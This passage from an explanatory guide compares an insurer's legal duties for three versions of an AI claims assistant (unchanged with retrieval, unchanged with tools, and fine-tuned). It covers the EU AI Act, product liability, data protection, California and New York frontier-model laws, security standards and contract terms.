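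The Act makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but the provider must document its judgement that a system qualifies before using it. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so it is unlikely to cover individual health pricing. The insurer should list the forbidden uses in its staff rules and also block underwriters' access to the assistant, because staff can easily forget a rule.

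A provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. When a company becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over information. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. If a host's acceptable-use policy does this, the company can have all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

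Companies also disagree about their role when a system is not high-risk. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that adds prompts and retrieval to GPT-4 and sells the result under its own name. The company accepts that it is a "downstream provider", meaning the provider of a system built on someone else's model. Unique AI, which sells a similarly built platform for financial firms, obtained a legal opinion and regards itself as only a distributor. The IT company's view is safer to follow, because the Act defines a provider by who develops a system and whose name is on it.

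### Dates and missing guidelines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates that matter most to companies building on a model:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
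| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August; new bans on sexual images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

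High-risk systems already in use before these rules apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If the insurer starts using a health pricing system in November 2027, before the rules apply, most of them won't cover it as long as the design stays the same. Switching to another base model in 2028 would probably end the exemption, although nobody has settled how large a change has to be. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one resists attacks better.

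The European Parliament and Council also extended the fines to breaches of the duty to cooperate with a company that takes over as provider, and of the duty to agree in writing what information a supplier will provide. They softened the rule on staff training, so providers and deployers have to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

Weakened refusals can now lead directly to a legal problem for systems that make images, video or audio. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The Regulation's explanatory text lists refusal training and filters among possible safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an image model should therefore check that these protections still work before supplying the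 model.

Guidelines on substantial modification would answer many of Schnurr's questions, but they appear to be late. In December 2025, the Commission promised a set of guidelines for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's statement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain as separate topics.

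The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed in May, but they cover only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission adopted final guidelines on transparency in July. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but mentioned no guidelines on substantial modification. Insurers that use AI to price life or health cover will need that template from December 2027.

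By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that the Act relies on, the one for quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until the guidelines are published, a company with a high-risk system should write down why it considers each change minor and include test results from before and after the change.

The Act's transparency rules are the part most likely to affect the insurer now. If customers talk to the assistant directly, the insurer has to make sure they know it is an AI. Providers of text-generating systems also have to mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the system only helps with ordinary editing. A tool that drafts whole letters may not qualify for that exception, so the insurer should check all three versions against the July guidelines.

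### Liability for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. People who suffer harm from a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

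The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if version C drafts a letter that wrongly rejects a £3,000 claim, the customer has to rely on the policy, national law and the insurance regulator. The Directive could apply, however, if a customer is hurt after following an app's advice to switch the power back on in a house still wet from a flood.

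The insurer would be the manufacturer of that app whether it fine-tuned the model or left it unchanged, because it built the app and supplied it under its own name. Fine-tuning mainly affects who shares the liability. If the model was already defective when the developer supplied it, the injured person may be able to sue the developer as well. If the insurer's training caused the defect, the developer has a good defence. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is also treated as its manufacturer.

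The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software, without a developer to share the cost. It is debatable whether this exemption covers an open-weight model from a large technology company, since the developer may earn money from it indirectly.

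Good records matter more under these rules. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Recorded results for the base and fine-tuned models on the same requests could show whether a fault came from the insurer's training. The insurer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

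The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for such a law. For now, claims over financial loss or discrimination depend largely on other laws, many of which differ between countries.

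### Personal data in the weights

Data protection law applies to training a model as well as using it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart require a legal basis for using personal data and limit the use of that data for new purposes. The insurer collected the details in its letters in order to settle claims, so it has to show that it may also use them to train a model. Using medical details requires an additional justification, and a general business interest in better letters is not enough.

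The amended AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when nothing else will work, but that permission doesn't cover teaching a model to write letters. Removing personal details before training is therefore the simplest legal solution. The insurer still needs a legal basis for the redaction itself, because its software has to read the original letters.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on when a trained model is anonymous. A model qualifies if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A company has to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The insurer's extraction tests with invented phone numbers are therefore legal evidence of whether its model is anonymous, but not proof.

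If version C doesn't pass that test, its weights may count as personal data. Customers' rights to see, correct or delete their information could then extend to the model, and a single deletion request might require the insurer to train a new adapter.

The Board also considered unlawfully trained models. A company that deploys another organisation's model should appropriately assess how the developer obtained the training data, especially if the model still contains personal information. The insurer can't investigate Meta's or OpenAI's entire training set, but it can read the published summary, look for regulators' decisions and record what it finds.

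Other duties depend on how the insurer uses the system:

- A host that handles customer data on the insurer's behalf needs a contract limiting what it does with the data, including logs and training files.
- The insurer has to assess the risks in advance if the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as large-scale use of medical reports probably would.
- If version B rejected claims without real human involvement, the rules on automated decisions would apply. A handler who approves every rejection in two seconds may not count as real involvement.

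### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold, but almost no company will reach that threshold by adapting a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

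A developer cannot avoid SB 53 by splitting its training into stages, because the law counts their combined computing power. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make the result a frontier model. The law would not count that total against a customer that then fine-tuned the model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power themselves to meet the threshold. The threshold is about 200 million times the insurer's 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

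New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An insurer could easily have that much revenue, but revenue alone doesn't make it a frontier developer.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output (distillation) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. A company planning distillation on that scale should check the final wording. Other companies benefit from these laws mainly because they can read the safety information that the largest developers must publish.

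### Who does what under the security standards

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides security work between several roles. Developers create a model or system, system operators run it within their organisation, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. One company can have several roles. In version A the insurer is the system operator, the data custodian for the documents and the developer of the software around the model, but another developer supplies the model. In version C the insurer also becomes a developer of the model.

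The code is voluntary and has 13 principles, which range from staff training to the safe disposal of data and models. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The code also recommends that companies document their data, models and prompts. This recommendation supports the insurer's plan to store each release's adapter, instructions and settings together.

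ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then a European standard, EN 304 223. A company can cite the standard in a contract, which is easier than negotiating every security measure. Complying with the standard doesn't create a legal presumption that a system meets the EU AI Act, because only compliance with standards adopted for that purpose does.

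In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing control overlays for AI. An overlay selects measures from NIST's general security catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. A 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

The overlay for assistants fits version A. Version B also needs the overlay for single agents because it can start payments, and version C needs the overlays for assistants and developers. The proposed overlay on fine-tuning covers predictive AI, so it would suit the insurer's document sorter better than its letter writer. The overlays are useful checklists even for companies outside the United States, and they complement the guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models.

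These documents divide the work by role but don't assign particular tasks to named people. The insurer still has to decide who can switch off the payment tool on a Sunday, who tells customers about a leak, and who checks that the host has fixed a flaw. It should settle these points with the host before signing a contract.

### Contract terms

A contract can move costs between companies, but it can't remove duties that the law places on one of them. The insurer should first compare the uses the host permits with what version B does, and repeat the comparison when it adds a tool. Hosts often prohibit using the model for certain high-risk decisions or require human review, and a breach may end both the service and any indemnity (a promise to cover certain legal claims).

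Contracts also restrict how a company uses a model's output. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 barred customers from using output to develop competing AI models, with exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for classifiers that the customer doesn't supply to others. A sorter trained on OpenAI's labels for the insurer's internal use would fit the second exception. It is less clear whether the terms allow a letter-writing model trained on thousands of letters from GPT, so the insurer should get written permission or train the model on letters that staff wrote.

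An indemnity usually covers claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. It rarely covers bad advice, mistaken payments or leaks that the customer's own settings caused. OpenAI's 2025 terms also excluded claims that arose because the customer modified the output, combined it with other products or turned off safety features. Handlers edit letters and the insurer adds its own documents, so the indemnity may protect even version A less than it first appears to.

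Developers of open-weight models generally don't promise to indemnify users against legal claims. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, allows commercial use and modification but provides the software without a warranty. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also lets most companies use and modify the model, subject to a list of prohibited uses. A company that distributes a modified version has to display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The licence also requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model.

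A liability cap can matter more than the indemnity. Suppose the insurer pays a host £40,000 a year and the contract limits the host's liability to one year's fees. If a fault on the host's side allows £10,000 of wrong payments a day for ten days, the loss is £100,000 and the insurer bears at least £60,000 of it.

If the insurer fine-tunes a model through an outside host, the contract should state who may use the training files and the tuned model, how long the host keeps them, and whether the insurer can download the weights or adapter. It should also require the host to give notice before changing the model version, filters or retirement date.

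EU financial firms have another reason to negotiate. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to them since January 2025, sets minimum terms for contracts with technology suppliers, including data locations, help after incidents and the right to end the contract. For critical functions, it also requires audit rights and an exit plan. If the insurer's Irish business falls under the law, a host's standard online terms may not meet its requirements.

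### Duties for versions A, B and C

The table assumes that all three versions remain internal claims tools and that some of their output reaches people in the EU.

| Subject | Version A: unchanged, with retrieval | Version B: unchanged, with tools | Version C: fine-tuned, on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider under the AI Act | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer, because the insurer's training run is far below the threshold; the insurer should still document its changes |
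| System provider under the AI Act | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| High-risk duties | None unless the purpose changes; block health pricing and staff ratings | As A; review whenever the insurer adds a tool | As A; fine-tuning on letters doesn't alter the purpose |
| Transparency | Support staff training; check the rules on marking text | As A | As A |
| Product liability | Low risk in internal use; insurer liable as manufacturer if it supplies an app to customers | As A; wrong payments are usually a contract matter | As A, but the developer may not share liability for defects from the insurer's training |
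| Personal data | Contract with the host; access rights; deletion of documents and copies | As A, with real human review of rejected claims | Legal basis for training; redaction; extraction tests; a new adapter if details have to come out |
| California and New York laws | No duties as a frontier developer | As A | As A |
| Security roles | System operator, data custodian, developer of the surrounding software | As A, with control of payments and permissions | All of these, and developer of the modified model |
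| Contract | Permitted use, indemnity, notice of model changes | As A, with liability for wrong payments and a plan for leaving the host | Licence terms; usually no warranty or indemnity from the developer |
| Records to keep | Model version, instructions, document sources, test results | As A, with every tool call and approval | As A, with file hashes, training data, settings and results from before and after training |
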